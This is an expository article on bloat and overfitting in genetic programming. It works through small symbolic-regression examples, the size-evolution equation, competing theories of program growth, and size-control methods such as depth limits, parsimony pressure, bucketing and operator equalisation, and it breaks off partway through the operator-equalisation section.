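# Bloat and overfitting in genetic programming: how program growth affects performance on unseen data, and which controls help

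## Genetic programming, bloat and overfitting

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that evolves computer programs or formulas by selection, crossover and mutation. John Koza's 1992 book gave the field much of its present form. Candidates can change in size as well as content, and most systems store them as trees. Most of the evidence on program growth comes from symbolic regression, a common use of GP that searches for both the structure and the constants of a formula to predict a numerical target from data. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes GP as still the main method for this task.

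Programs evolved by genetic programming often grow much larger with little gain in fitness, which researchers call bloat. They also often overfit, which means they fit the data used in the search in ways that worsen their fit to other data from the same source. Many people have hoped to solve both problems by keeping programs small.

### One generation

A tree has functions at its internal nodes and variables or constants at its leaves. The formula x + 1 is a tree of three nodes, with a plus sign above x and 1. Program size usually means the number of nodes.

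A GP run begins by building random trees from functions and leaves that the user has chosen. In this example, the data are three pairs of an input x and a target y: (0, 0.1), (1, 0.9) and (2, 2.1). The population has four programs, x + 1, x·x, the constant 2, and x − 3·x, though real populations hold hundreds or thousands. The system runs each program on each input and compares the outputs with the targets. A usual measure of fitness in regression is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences, so lower is better. The outputs of x + 1 are 1, 2 and 3, which miss the targets by 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, for an MSE of 0.94. The other scores are 1.21 for x·x, 1.61 for the constant and 15.21 for x − 3·x.

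Tournament selection then picks the parents. It draws a few programs at random, here two, and keeps the fittest. Only the ranking matters, so a slightly better program wins as surely as a far better one. A mediocre program can still become a parent if it is drawn with a worse one. Suppose that x + 1 beats the constant 2, and x·x beats x − 3·x.

Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and replaces the subtree at the first node with a copy of the subtree at the second. For example, replacing the 1 in x + 1 with the whole of x·x gives x + x·x, which has five nodes and an MSE of 5.48, worse than either parent. Most changes to a working program damage it. Subtree mutation replaces a random subtree with a newly generated one. Replacing the same 1 with x − x gives x + (x − x), which has an MSE of 0.01. This is by far the best program so far, but its five nodes compute the same function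 as the single node x.

The children, often with some unchanged copies of their parents, form the next generation. The cycle repeats until a program is good enough or the generation limit is reached. The loop uses no data beyond the three points, and it does not take program size into account unless the user adds a rule such as a depth limit or a penalty on large programs (parsimony pressure).

### Noise, and three kinds of data

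Suppose the true relationship behind the three points is y = x, but random measurement errors, called noise, shifted the targets by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The fitness calculation uses only the shifted targets, so reproducing the noise improves a program's fitness as much as reproducing the true relationship does. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) describes an overfitted model as one that models the noise in its training data.

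The survey recommends dividing the available data into three parts. Training data determine fitness during the search. Validation data are kept out of the fitness calculation and used to choose a program, a setting or a stopping point. Test data are used for neither the search nor the choice, and the error on them is the test error. Separate test data are needed because a program picked from a thousand for its low validation error was partly lucky on the validation data, so its error will be higher on other data. Cross-validation, which repeats the training several times with a different part of the data left out each time, suits GP less well. As Dabhi and Chaudhary point out, each repetition can produce a different formula, so the average error is not the error of any particular formula.

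### What the two words mean

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness on the training data. Overfitting is improvement on the training data that comes with higher error on unseen data. Neither definition depends on the other. Bomarito, Leser and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Bayesian Model Selection for Reducing Bloat and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*.

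The word "matching" is imprecise. Bomarito and colleagues define bloat as growth with minimal improvement in fitness, and Aldeia as growth without a justified improvement in error, but neither gives a threshold. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, use the term more loosely, which causes a bigger problem. They introduce bloat as growth that is not always justified by better performance, and give performance on unseen data as their example. Including unseen data makes "bloat harms generalisation" partly true by definition, whereas an experiment could refute the claim if bloat were defined by training fitness.

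Inactive code, which the GP literature calls introns, is the part of a program that does not affect its output on the training inputs, like the x − x above. Banzhaf and Bakurov measured how much of it ordinary tree GP accumulates. They evolved populations of 100 programs for 100 generations on five real regression problems, with no depth limit. For each program, they computed the outputs of every subtree on the training data, then replaced large subtrees with the smallest subtree that gave the same outputs. This removed half to two thirds of the average program without changing its predictions, apart from rare rounding errors.

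Bloat can also consist of active code. The formula 0.5·x + 0.5·x has seven nodes and gives the same predictions as x, but deleting either half would change the output. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's runs, the simplified programs also grew after some generations, but much more slowly than the full ones.

### Four programs for three points

The three points are enough to show that bloat and overfitting can occur separately. The table compares four programs on the training data and at two new inputs, x = 3 and x = 4, where the true values are 3 and 4.

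| Program | Nodes | Training MSE | Error at x = 3 | Error at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| x + (x − x)(x·x + 3) | 11 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 + x(0.6 + 0.2x) | 9 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| x + 0.1·cos(πx) | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A run that moves from x to the eleven-node program has bloated, because it has added ten nodes without improving fitness. It has not overfitted, because every prediction is the same as before. A run that moves from x to the nine-node quadratic has overfitted, because it has removed training error that was only noise and now makes large errors at 3 and 4. That growth is hardly bloat, since it produced the best possible training score. The largest program in the table predicts unseen points as well as x does, while a smaller program has the largest errors on them.

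The cosine program also overfits, but mildly. It passes through the same three noisy targets as the quadratic and is never wrong by more than 0.1 at any input. Functional complexity, which is the irregularity of a program's input-output behaviour regardless of its size, does not explain in any simple way why the quadratic overfits more, since the cosine curve oscillates forever and the quadratic bends only once. The choice of test points matters more. The quadratic is also never wrong by more than 0.1 between 0 and 2, and all its serious errors lie outside the range of the training inputs. On test inputs drawn from inside that range, the two programs would look about equally good.

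A limit of ten nodes would exclude the harmless eleven-node program but allow the harmful quadratic. A limit of seven would leave only x, the best of the four. How well a size limit works therefore depends on where the user sets it and on which larger programs the search would otherwise have found.

Code that has no effect on the training data may have a large effect on other inputs. The expression (x − x)(x·x + 3) is harmless because it equals zero for every input. The program x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), also eleven nodes long, is different. Its added product is zero at the training inputs 0, 1 and 2, so it is inactive there and the MSE stays at 0.01, but the product adds 6 at x = 3 and 24 at x = 4. This program has bloated and its test error is large, yet it has not overfitted in the strict sense, because the training error never improved.

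### Bias and variance

To explain why the quadratic goes so wrong, statisticians imagine running the whole procedure many times, each time on a fresh training set. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) repeats Ron Kohavi and David Wolpert's plain definitions.

 In the wording that *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* adopts, squared bias measures how closely the average prediction over all those training sets matches the target, and variance measures how much the prediction "bounces around" from one training set to the next. For squared error the parts add up:

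expected error = squared bias + variance + noise in the new target itself

Exactly one quadratic passes through any three points at x = 0, 1 and 2, and its prediction at x = 3 is y₀ − 3y₁ + 3y₂, where y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the three measured targets. When the truth is y = x, the prediction averages 0 − 3 + 6 = 3, the true value, so the bias is zero. But the formula multiplies the noise in the three targets by 1, −3 and 3. If the noise in each target is independent with variance σ², the variance of the prediction is (1 + 9 + 9)σ² = 19σ². At x = 4 it is 109σ². With the noise in the example, the error at x = 3 is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7, as in the table.

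A procedure that always predicts the mean of the three targets has the opposite fault. Its variance is only σ²/3, but its average prediction is 1 where the truth is 3, so its squared bias is 4. Flexible procedures can fit both the truth and the noise, while rigid ones fit neither. This trade-off between bias and variance is the classical reason to expect size limits to help, since a limit reduces the number of formulas available. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) argues that in GP a larger size budget allows more tree structures, which may raise the risk of overfitting.

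Two GP runs on the same data can return different programs. *Characterising Genetic Programming Error Through Extended Bias and Variance Decomposition* (Owen, Dick and Whigham, 2020) therefore splits variance into an external part, due to the limited sample of data, and an internal part, due to the algorithm's random choices. *Bias-variance decomposition in Genetic Programming* (Kowaliw and Doursat, 2016) estimated bias and variance from 50 pairs of training set and random seed, using linear GP, in which programs are lists of instructions. The variance between runs came mainly from the initial population and much less from the choice of training samples. So a size control that lowers test error may have made the search more consistent without reducing overfitting.

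### Growth and test error in the same run

Bloat and overfitting often occur together in practice. Bomarito and colleagues designed an experiment to provoke both. They generated 50 training sets, each with 20 noisy points from the curve 2 sin(x) + 3, and allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so no evolved formula could match the curve exactly. They ran a standard algorithm on each set with 120 programs for 1,000 generations. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the formulas kept growing and the training error kept falling, though slowly after about generation 100. The error on 1,000 fresh points fell at first and then rose steadily.

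We can't tell from this run whether growth caused the rise in test error, because two other things increased at the same time. The later generations also brought more selection for closeness to the same 20 noisy targets, and more constants for the system to tune to them. Either could raise the test error.

Published work is divided on whether controlling bloat also reduces overfitting. Dabhi and Chaudhary list better generalisation among the benefits of controlling bloat, but the same survey reports that bloat and overfitting are independent. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, make the more cautious claim that eliminating one does not necessarily eliminate the other. They note that this seems to contradict the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest total code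 for itself and the data. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that early work on overfitting in GP focused on smaller models, but later research found that size alone does not determine how well a model generalises.

The four programs prove that bloat and overfitting do not necessarily occur together, since one bloats without overfitting and another overfits without being the largest. This is a weaker claim than that the two are independent, and the programs don't show how often real searches produce each case. The useful question is therefore when controlling size also reduces test error.

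Large programs cause problems whether or not they overfit. The number of node evaluations in a run is roughly the number of generations times the population size, the number of training cases and the average program size. With 500 programs, 50 generations and 1,000 cases, an average of 20 nodes means 500 million node evaluations, and an average of 200 means 5 billion. Banzhaf and Bakurov add that larger programs need more memory to store and are harder to read. Poor readability is a serious problem for symbolic regression because, according to Aldeia, the method's main appeal is that it produces formulas people can read and analyse.

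## Why evolved programs grow

Subtree crossover does not make programs longer on average, because when two parents swap subtrees, one child gains exactly the nodes that the other loses. Growth in average program size must have another cause, which researchers have debated since the early 1990s. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in the textbook chapter *GP Theory and its Applications*, review the main proposals and conclude that no single theory is accepted yet.

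### The size-evolution equation

Any explanation has to agree with an exact result by Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee about the mean program size:

E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ · (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

Here μ(t) is the mean program size in generation t, and the sum runs over all program sizes ℓ. Φ(ℓ, t) is the proportion of programs that have size ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size. The equation holds for any selection method and for any subtree crossover that treats the two parents alike. Crossover does not appear in the equation, so the mean size changes as if only selection acted on the population.

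The same equation can be written as a covariance. If the chance of selection is proportional to fitness f, with higher values better, then p(ℓ, t) is Φ(ℓ, t) times the average fitness at size ℓ, divided by the average fitness of the whole population. Substituting this gives

expected change in mean size = Cov(ℓ, f) / mean fitness

Programs grow on average when larger ones are fitter and shrink when they are less fit. In tournament selection, the same relationship holds with each program's expected number of selections in place of its fitness. Covariant parsimony pressure, a method for controlling size, uses this relationship to keep the mean size steady.

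The four programs from the first example, x + 1, x·x, the constant 2 and x − 3·x, have 3, 3, 1 and 5 nodes, so their mean size is 3. In tournaments of two, where both draws may pick the same program, the chances of selection from best to worst are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The expected mean size of the next generation is therefore (21 + 15 + 3 + 5)/16 = 2.75. The expected mean falls because the largest program is also the worst. If the constant and x − 3·x had each other's scores, it would be 3.25.

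Some growth occurs because random starting programs are often too small to fit the data, so selection favors larger ones. This does not explain why selection keeps favoring larger programs after fitness has nearly stopped improving.

### Protection from harmful crossover

McPhee and Justin Miller proposed in 1995 that a program succeeds partly by having children that behave as it does. Inactive code makes such children more likely. For example, the eleven-node program x + (x − x)(x·x + 3) makes the same predictions as x. Five of its nodes are in the factor (x·x + 3), which has no effect because it is multiplied by zero. If crossover cuts at any of those five nodes, the child makes the same predictions as its parent. In the one-node program x, crossover can only replace the whole program, and most replacements are worse.

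The two programs have the same fitness, so selection picks them equally often. The difference appears one generation later, when the short program's damaged children lose their tournaments and the long program's intact children do not. This fits the size-evolution equation, because selection causes the growth.

Very large programs do seem to have this protection. Langdon (2000) found in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* that subtree crossover stopped being disruptive once programs reached about a million nodes. This shows that size protects programs, but they could have grown for another reason.

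In 1994, Walter Tackett tested the theory that programs grow to protect themselves from damage by crossover. He used a gentler form called brood recombination, which crosses the same two parents several times at different points and keeps only the best two children. If the theory is right, less damage should mean less growth. According to Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, Tackett rejected the theory because growth did not slow. However, choosing the best of a brood also adds a second round of selection, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of reduced damage. After their own experiments, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) concluded in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* only that the theory is incomplete.

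### Removal bias

Terence Soule and James Foster noticed that inactive code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees. When crossover replaces inactive code, it therefore removes little but can insert a subtree of any size. The children that crossover doesn't harm tend to be larger than their parents.

The eleven-node program has eleven subtrees, one rooted at each node, with an average size of 37/11, or about 3.4 nodes. The five harmless cuts remove 2.2 nodes on average. If the other parent is a copy of the same program, the inserted subtree averages 3.4 nodes, so an unharmed child gains about 1.2 nodes on average. The other six cuts remove an average of 4.3 nodes, so those children lose about one node on average. Over all eleven cuts, the gains and losses cancel, as the equation requires. Mean program size rises only when selection discards the damaged children, which are shorter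 on average.

Removal bias can occur even when all the code is active. Dabhi and Chaudhary describe an extension based on the correlation between the depth of a change and the fitness of the child. If changes near the leaves usually do less harm, small removals are safer than large ones.

If the difference in size between removed and inserted subtrees drives growth, limiting that difference should slow growth. Size-fair crossover does this by restricting the size of the inserted subtree based on the size of the one it replaces. Langdon (1999), in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers*, reported much less growth and no loss of performance. This result supports removal bias but doesn't rule out other explanations, because limiting changes in size will also slow growth that has another cause.

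### Long programs outnumber short ones

Another explanation, from William Langdon and Poli, needs neither inactive code nor crossover. It starts from the number of programs at each size. With the functions +, − and · and the leaves x and 1, there are:

| Nodes | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 144 |
| 7 | 2,160 |
| 9 | 36,288 |
| 11 | 653,184 |

Many of these programs compute the same function. Above a certain size, the fraction of programs that compute any given function is roughly constant. Poli, Langdon and McPhee cite proofs of this for tree programs without side effects and for machine code without loops. If the fraction were already constant at nine nodes, 18 times as many eleven-node programs as nine-node programs would compute x.

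Late in a run, most new programs are no better than their parents. Selection discards the worse ones and keeps those that are about equal. Most programs with that fitness are long, so the population drifts towards long programs. Langdon, Soule and colleagues suggest that this is the main cause of bloat, and that any search over programs of variable length will produce bloat unless something in the search favours short ones.

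This would explain why programs also grow in runs that use mutation alone, provided that selection depends on fitness. It also fits evidence that growth can slow in long runs. Langdon predicted that program size would eventually rise with the square of the number of generations. Runs of up to 50 generations had shown exponents of 1.2 to 1.5, so he extended two simple benchmarks to 600 generations. The continuous problem reached the quadratic limit. In the discrete problem, growth slowed as the population converged, because selection has little effect when nearly all programs have the same fitness.

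The larger number of long programs does not explain growth by itself, however. If every program has the same fitness, long ones still outnumber short ones, yet the equation predicts no change in mean size under subtree crossover. Dignum and Poli (2008) tested this case in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*. They started from binary trees of 15 nodes each, gave all programs the same fitness and applied crossover for 500 generations. The final mean size was 14.49 nodes. The counting argument holds only if selection removes damaged programs and the operators can reach the long ones.

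### Crossover makes tiny programs

Although the mean in that experiment barely moved, the spread of sizes changed completely. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, give a formula for the distribution that crossover produces without selection. For binary trees with n internal nodes it is

Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) · C(2n+1, n) · (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ · pⁿ

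where C(2n+1, n) is a binomial coefficient and p depends on the initial mean size. For a mean of 15 nodes, p is about 0.358. The formula then gives 18% of programs a single node and 40% five nodes or fewer, even though every program began with 15. Dignum and Poli's populations of 100,000 programs matched it closely.

Crossover bias is the theory that this distribution causes bloat. Crossover keeps producing tiny programs. On most problems they are too simple to score well, so selection removes them, which raises the mean size of the parents. Crossover then preserves that higher mean but produces more tiny programs, and the cycle repeats.

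Dignum and Poli found that a size limit makes crossover produce even more short programs. The theory therefore predicts faster growth until the population reaches the limit. They tested this on a task in which programs must determine whether the number of ones among four bits is even. Over 100 runs with selection, the most common program size rose faster under tighter limits during the first 10 to 15 generations. Silva reports that populations bloat more easily if their initial sizes already follow the crossover distribution.

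In a more direct test, Dignum and Poli gave all programs equal fitness but barred any program from becoming a parent once it had appeared a set number of times. This mostly excluded short programs, because there are so few different ones. Mean program size rose, and it rose faster when fewer repeats were allowed. The experiment confirms that excluding short programs is enough to cause growth, but it does not show how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from this.

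There are reasons to doubt that crossover bias fully explains bloat. It can't explain growth under mutation alone. The effect also weakens as programs get larger. At a mean of 101 nodes, the formula gives only 6% single-node programs, compared with 18% for smaller programs. And if crossover bias is the cause, brood recombination should reduce bloat, since tiny, unfit children lose to their siblings before they enter the population. Silva tested this by predicting how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream, using 241 molecular features of 260 compounds. Broods of various sizes gave somewhat better fitness for a given program size, but the general trend matched standard GP, and Silva attributed most of the difference to the extra search. Operator equalisation, a size control inspired by the crossover bias theory, behaved very differently. Silva suspects that it works because it spreads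 the population almost evenly over program sizes.

### The case of Cartesian GP

Cartesian GP hardly bloats, even though it has inactive code and selects for fitness. It stores a program as a fixed-length list of nodes, and each node takes its inputs from earlier nodes or from the data. Only nodes with a path to the output are active, so the number of active nodes can change while the list stays the same length. The usual algorithm has no crossover. It makes four mutated copies of one parent and replaces the parent if a copy is at least as good.

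Turner and Miller (2014), in *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, ran this algorithm 50 times on each of two problems, a six-bit version of the parity task and a symbolic regression. Each run used 100 nodes and lasted 10,000 generations. They divided the relative growth in active nodes by the relative improvement in fitness, so a steady rise in this ratio would indicate bloat. The ratio did not rise steadily on either problem, and active nodes increased only while fitness improved.

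Turner and Miller then tested two proposed reasons for the absence of bloat. *What Bloat?* (Miller, 2001) proposed that when the search is stuck, most harmless mutations hit inactive nodes and so cannot change the size of the active program. Turner and Miller allowed mutations only in active nodes, and bloat still did not appear. The second proposed reason was that nodes near the inputs are more likely to be active, because more nodes can connect to them, which favours small programs. Turner and Miller removed this bias by letting nodes connect in any direction, and again found no bloat. This second test is less convincing than it looks, because on average between 70 and 85 of the 100 nodes were then active, which left little room to grow. The cause remains unknown, and Turner and Miller do not rule out that the inactive nodes themselves prevent bloat.

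These results count against any theory in which inactive code and selection are sufficient for bloat. They don't affect the crossover bias theory, since there is no crossover. The counting argument can still hold with an adjustment. In a list of fixed length, the most numerous programs are not the longest ones, so drift should take programs only as far as a typical number of active nodes. Turner and Miller measured that number by running the search with fitness switched off. When they allowed many nodes, searches with fitness switched on ended up with a similar percentage of active nodes.

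The protection theory may also still hold for tree GP, because its operators differ from Turner and Miller's. Crossover in tree GP usually makes one cut, however large the program, so extra inactive code lowers the chance that the cut is harmful. Turner and Miller's mutation changed each gene with a probability of 3%, so adding inactive nodes did not make the active ones less likely to change. None of their experiments isolates the effect of this difference.

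### Three routes from growth to test error

Growth can raise test error because the added code fits noise. Only live code, meaning code that changes the predictions on the training data, can do this. Ordinary least squares illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a formula can represent the true relationship and has k adjustable constants, each multiplying a fixed term. If it is fitted to n points with noise variance σ², its expected error is σ²(1 − k/n) on the training data and σ²(1 + k/n) on fresh measurements at the same inputs. With 20 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, going from 2 constants to 10 lowers the training error from 0.225 to 0.125 and raises the error on fresh measurements from 0.275 to 0.375. GP also searches over the form of the formula, which gives it more ways to fit noise.

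Growth also uses up computing time. With a fixed number of node evaluations, a run whose programs are ten times as large completes only a tenth as many generations. If program size grows with the square of the number of generations, running for twice as many generations takes about eight times as many node evaluations. A search that runs out of evaluations may return a program that has not yet captured the true relationship. Such a program underfits, with high error on both the training and test data. Stopping early can help, though, if the remaining generations would only have fitted noise.

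The remaining route involves code that is inactive on the training inputs and becomes active on new ones. Suppose the true relationship is y = x, every training input is below 10, and the search finds the program

if x > 10 then junk else x

Suppose a program returns x on every training input but runs junk code at x = 11, which is outside the training data. Its training error is as low as that of the program x, whatever the junk is. Crossover and mutation can rewrite the junk for hundreds of generations without changing the program's fitness, so selection never corrects it. If the junk is x·x·x, the program predicts 1,331 at x = 11.

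How much this matters depends on the new inputs. If they come from the same source as the training data, they will rarely reach a branch that no training input reached. If a branch chosen in advance covers 3% of inputs, there is about a 5% chance that 100 random training points all miss it. But rare errors can be enormous. If one new input in a hundred were 11, the junk above would add about 17,000 to the mean squared error. Such errors may be common on inputs from outside the training range.

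Division causes a similar problem. The program x + (x − x)/(x − 12) equals x everywhere except at 12, where it is undefined. Many GP systems return an arbitrary value when a program divides by zero, and others discard programs that fail on the training data. Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that neither precaution guarantees sensible behaviour on inputs absent from the training data.

### Which growth is harmless

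The protection theory and the original form of removal bias predict growth in inactive code. This growth leaves the training predictions unchanged, so it cannot fit noise. It uses computing time, however, and is harmless on new data only if the code stays inactive there. The counting argument predicts growth among programs with equal training fitness. These programs may contain active or inactive code and can give different outputs on new inputs, so test error may rise or fall while training error stays the same.

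Crossover bias explains why selection favours programs that are not tiny, but not what their extra nodes do. Those nodes might capture the true relationship, fit noise or do nothing.

All four explanations would apply even to data without noise. Growth that fits noise follows more directly from the size-evolution equation. Once a population has captured the true relationship, a larger formula can still score better by matching the errors in the targets, which makes the covariance between size and fitness positive. This growth is not bloat in the strict sense, although it can look like bloat when the gains are small. The noisy runs by Bomarito and colleagues fit this description. Inactive code and code that fits noise can also grow in the same run.

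## How size controls work

Programs grow through a repeated cycle of evaluation, selection, breeding and survival, and a size control can act at any of these stages. Kubalík groups the main methods by stage in *Genetic Programming & Bloat*. Penalties change the fitness score, tie-breaking rules change the choice of parents, and size-fair crossover changes how parents produce children. Limits restrict which children enter the next generation.

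In a hypothetical run, program A has 20 nodes and a training error of 0.100, while program B has 60 nodes and a training error of 0.095. Without size control, B beats A in every tournament. Its 40 extra nodes may capture part of the true relationship or may fit noise.

### Fixed and dynamic limits

Koza limited trees to 17 levels for most problems, and later systems often use the same limit. If crossover produces a child with more than 17 levels, the system discards it and copies one parent into the next generation. *Symbolic Regression for Knowledge Discovery* (Kronberger, 2010) describes a version that first crosses the same parents again and copies one of them only after a set number of failures.

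Depth is a loose measure of size. If every function takes two arguments, a tree within a 17-level limit can hold up to 131,071 nodes, while a lopsided tree of 35 nodes can have 18 levels and exceed the limit. Program B's 60 nodes could fit into six levels or stretch over about thirty. Kronberger therefore combined the depth limit with a limit of 250 nodes. Under a limit of 50 nodes, B would never enter the population, however low its error.

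A size limit has no effect until programs reach it, and then it interferes with the search. Kronberger points out that when most programs are close to the limit, few crossover points give a legal child, so improvements become harder to find. If parents are copied in place of illegal children, programs near the limit leave the most unchanged copies of themselves, because they have the most illegal children. Other programs leave children that crossover has usually damaged.

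Sara Silva and Ernesto Costa designed dynamic limits so that users need not guess the right depth in advance. As Silva describes the method, the limit starts low, usually at the maximum depth of the initial random trees. The system accepts any child within the limit. It accepts a deeper child only if that child is the best program found so far, and then raises the limit to the child's depth. Otherwise, it replaces the child with a parent. In the "heavy" variant, the limit also falls when a new best program is shallower, though never below its starting value. The "very heavy" variant removes that floor. When the limit falls, programs that are now too deep stay in the population, and their children may be as deep as the deeper parent.

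Suppose A is the best program so far, the depth limit is eight levels, and B has ten. Because B has a lower error than A, the system accepts it and raises the limit to ten. If the run had already found a program with an error of 0.094, the system would reject B, even though B beats A. A version that Kronberger tested also requires a minimum gain, with a suggested value of 1.5% for each extra level. B improves on A by 5.3%, which is enough for two extra levels but not for four.

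A limit can also apply to the whole population. Silva (2008), in *Controlling Bloat*, proposed resource-limited GP, which caps the total number of nodes across all programs. When the nodes run out, the system discards some programs and the population shrinks. A limit of 10,000 nodes allows 500 programs the size of A but only 166 the size of B. The limit can rise or fall with the population's average fitness.

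### A price per node

Linear parsimony pressure adds a fixed price for every node to the error:

penalised error = error + c · size

The parsimony coefficient c sets the penalty for each unit of program size. Program A scores 0.100 + 20c and B scores 0.095 + 60c, so B wins only if 40c is less than 0.005, which means that c is below 0.000125. Tournament selection uses only the ranking, so the result switches abruptly at this value. B always beats A when c is 0.000124 and always loses when c is 0.000126.

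The right parsimony coefficient depends on the units of the error. If the error is a mean squared error and the user switches the target from metres to centimetres, every error grows 10,000-fold and the break-even coefficient rises from 0.000125 to 1.25. A coefficient that works on one dataset can therefore be useless on another.

The chosen value of c can also become unsuitable during a run. With c at 0.0001, B's extra nodes add a penalty of 0.004, which hardly matters early on, when errors may differ by 0.2. Later, when the leading programs differ by 0.001, eleven extra nodes are enough to reverse their order. Kubalík notes a related problem with nonlinear fitness measures, where going from 0.90 to 0.91 may be a greater achievement than going from 0.7 to 0.9, but a linear penalty gives it a twentieth of the weight.

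One variant penalizes only the nodes above a threshold, so smaller programs are compared on error alone. With a threshold of 50, A has no penalty and B is penalized for ten nodes, so B wins if the penalty per node is below 0.0005.

### Covariant parsimony pressure

A constant coefficient gives only partial control over the average size, as Dabhi and Chaudhary note. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, instead recalculate the coefficient during the run. They start from the covariance form of the size-evolution equation, with f as fitness, higher being better, and ℓ as size. If selection uses the adjusted fitness f − cℓ, the equation becomes

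expected change in mean size = [Cov(ℓ, f) − c · Var(ℓ)] / mean adjusted fitness

The change is zero when

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. Subtracting the slope times a program's size from its fitness leaves an adjusted fitness that is uncorrelated with size, so on average selection favours neither large nor small programs.

In a population that contains only A and B, with fitness equal to 1 minus the error, the fitnesses are 0.900 and 0.905. The covariance of size and fitness is 0.05 and the variance of size is 400, so c is 0.000125, the same as the break-even value for the linear penalty. Both programs get an adjusted fitness of 0.8975, so selection picks them equally often and the expected mean size stays at 40. In a larger population, the other programs also affect c. If 40 extra nodes typically raise fitness by 0.008,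 B's gain of 0.005 is below average and selection favors A. If larger programs are less fit on average, c is negative and the adjustment rewards size, because the method keeps the mean size from falling as well as from rising.

Poli and McPhee also made the mean size follow a target that grew in some phases of a run and shrank in others. Reducing the mean size can require a far larger penalty than keeping it steady. Selection has to pick A 55% of the time to reduce the expected mean size of A and B from 40 to 38 nodes. When the chance of selection is proportional to adjusted fitness, this requires a penalty coefficient of about 0.0039. The penalty for B's extra nodes is then 31 times the fitness it gains from its lower error. Kronberger warns of the risk that size rather than fitness will come to drive selection.

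The derivation assumes selection in proportion to fitness, and the method controls mean program size only in expectation. Kronberger found that program sizes fluctuated more under tournament selection. In extreme cases, the whole population fell to the minimum size within a few generations.

### Ties, buckets and double tournaments

Lexicographic parsimony pressure doesn't require choosing a size penalty. It compares two programs by error first and uses size only to break an exact tie. B therefore beats A, and would still do so if B's error were 0.0999 or if B had 6,000 nodes. When two programs make identical predictions, such as x and x + (x − x)(x·x + 3), the shorter one wins.

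Researchers disagree about how often exact ties occur in symbolic regression. Kubalík describes them as rare, because adding code at the bottom of a tree makes small changes to the error. Naik and Dabhi (2013), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, write that many programs have identical fitness on the same benchmark, x⁴ + x³ + x² + x. The frequency probably depends on the functions and constants available, since evolved constants make small differences in error more likely.

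Bucketing creates more ties by treating programs of similar rank as equally fit. Direct bucketing sorts the population by fitness and divides it into a chosen number of equal-sized buckets, keeping programs with identical fitness together. Suppose B ranks 35th and A 38th among 500 programs, all with different errors. With 25 buckets of 20, both are in the bucket for ranks 21 to 40, so A wins because it is smaller. With 100 buckets of five, they fall into different buckets, so B wins because it is fitter.

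Bucketing uses only ranks, so unlike a linear penalty, it gives the same result whether the target is in metres or centimetres. But the outcome for A and B depends on how many other programs rank between them. Early in a run there may be none, so A wins, but later there may be a hundred, so B wins.

Ratio bucketing puts better programs in smaller buckets. With a ratio of one half, the worst 250 of the 500 programs share a bucket, the next 125 share another, and so on until the best program has a bucket to itself. A and B are both in the bucket for ranks 32 to 62, so A wins because it is smaller. Size now decides most contests between poor programs but few between good ones.

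Double tournament selection chooses each parent in two rounds. Usually, several ordinary tournaments on fitness produce the finalists, and a final tournament on size picks the parent. The user sets the size of the fitness tournaments, the strength of the size tournament and which round comes first. The strength is a number D between 1 and 2, and the smaller of two finalists wins with probability D/2. If D is 1.4, A, the smaller program, beats B in the final 70% of the time, even if B's error is 0.010, because the final ignores fitness. If A and B met in the fitness round, B would win and A would not reach the final.

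### The Tarpeian method

Before the system calculates any errors, the Tarpeian method finds the average program size and gives each new program above that average a very poor fitness with a fixed probability W. The system does not evaluate the penalized programs, which saves time.

If the average size is 40 and W is 0.3, B has a 30% chance of receiving the poor score, whatever its error. Otherwise it competes normally and beats A. Neither program is at risk if the average is 70, and both are if it is 15. Losing a good program is less serious when it has many copies, because about seven in ten survive, but a newly found program may exist only once. Kubalík calls the method overly aggressive for this reason and notes that it is very sensitive to W. Kronberger mentions a covariant version that sets the probability automatically from the covariance of size and fitness.

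### Operator equalisation

Operator equalisation controls the whole distribution of sizes. It divides programs into bins by size and limits the number in each bin. With bins five nodes wide, A belongs to bin 4, for 16 to 20 nodes, and B to bin 12, for 56 to 60 nodes. In the first version, the user chose the capacities and the maximum size. The later, self-adjusting version recalculates the capacities in every generation:

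capacity of a bin = population size × average fitness in the bin / sum of the average fitnesses of all bins

The system creates children as usual and then, as Silva explains, checks each one:

- If the child's bin exists and has room, the child enters.
- If the bin is full, the child enters only if it is better than every program already in the bin, and the capacity rises by one.
- If no bin exists for a child of that size, it enters only if it is the best program found so far. The system then creates its bin, with one place in each missing bin below it.

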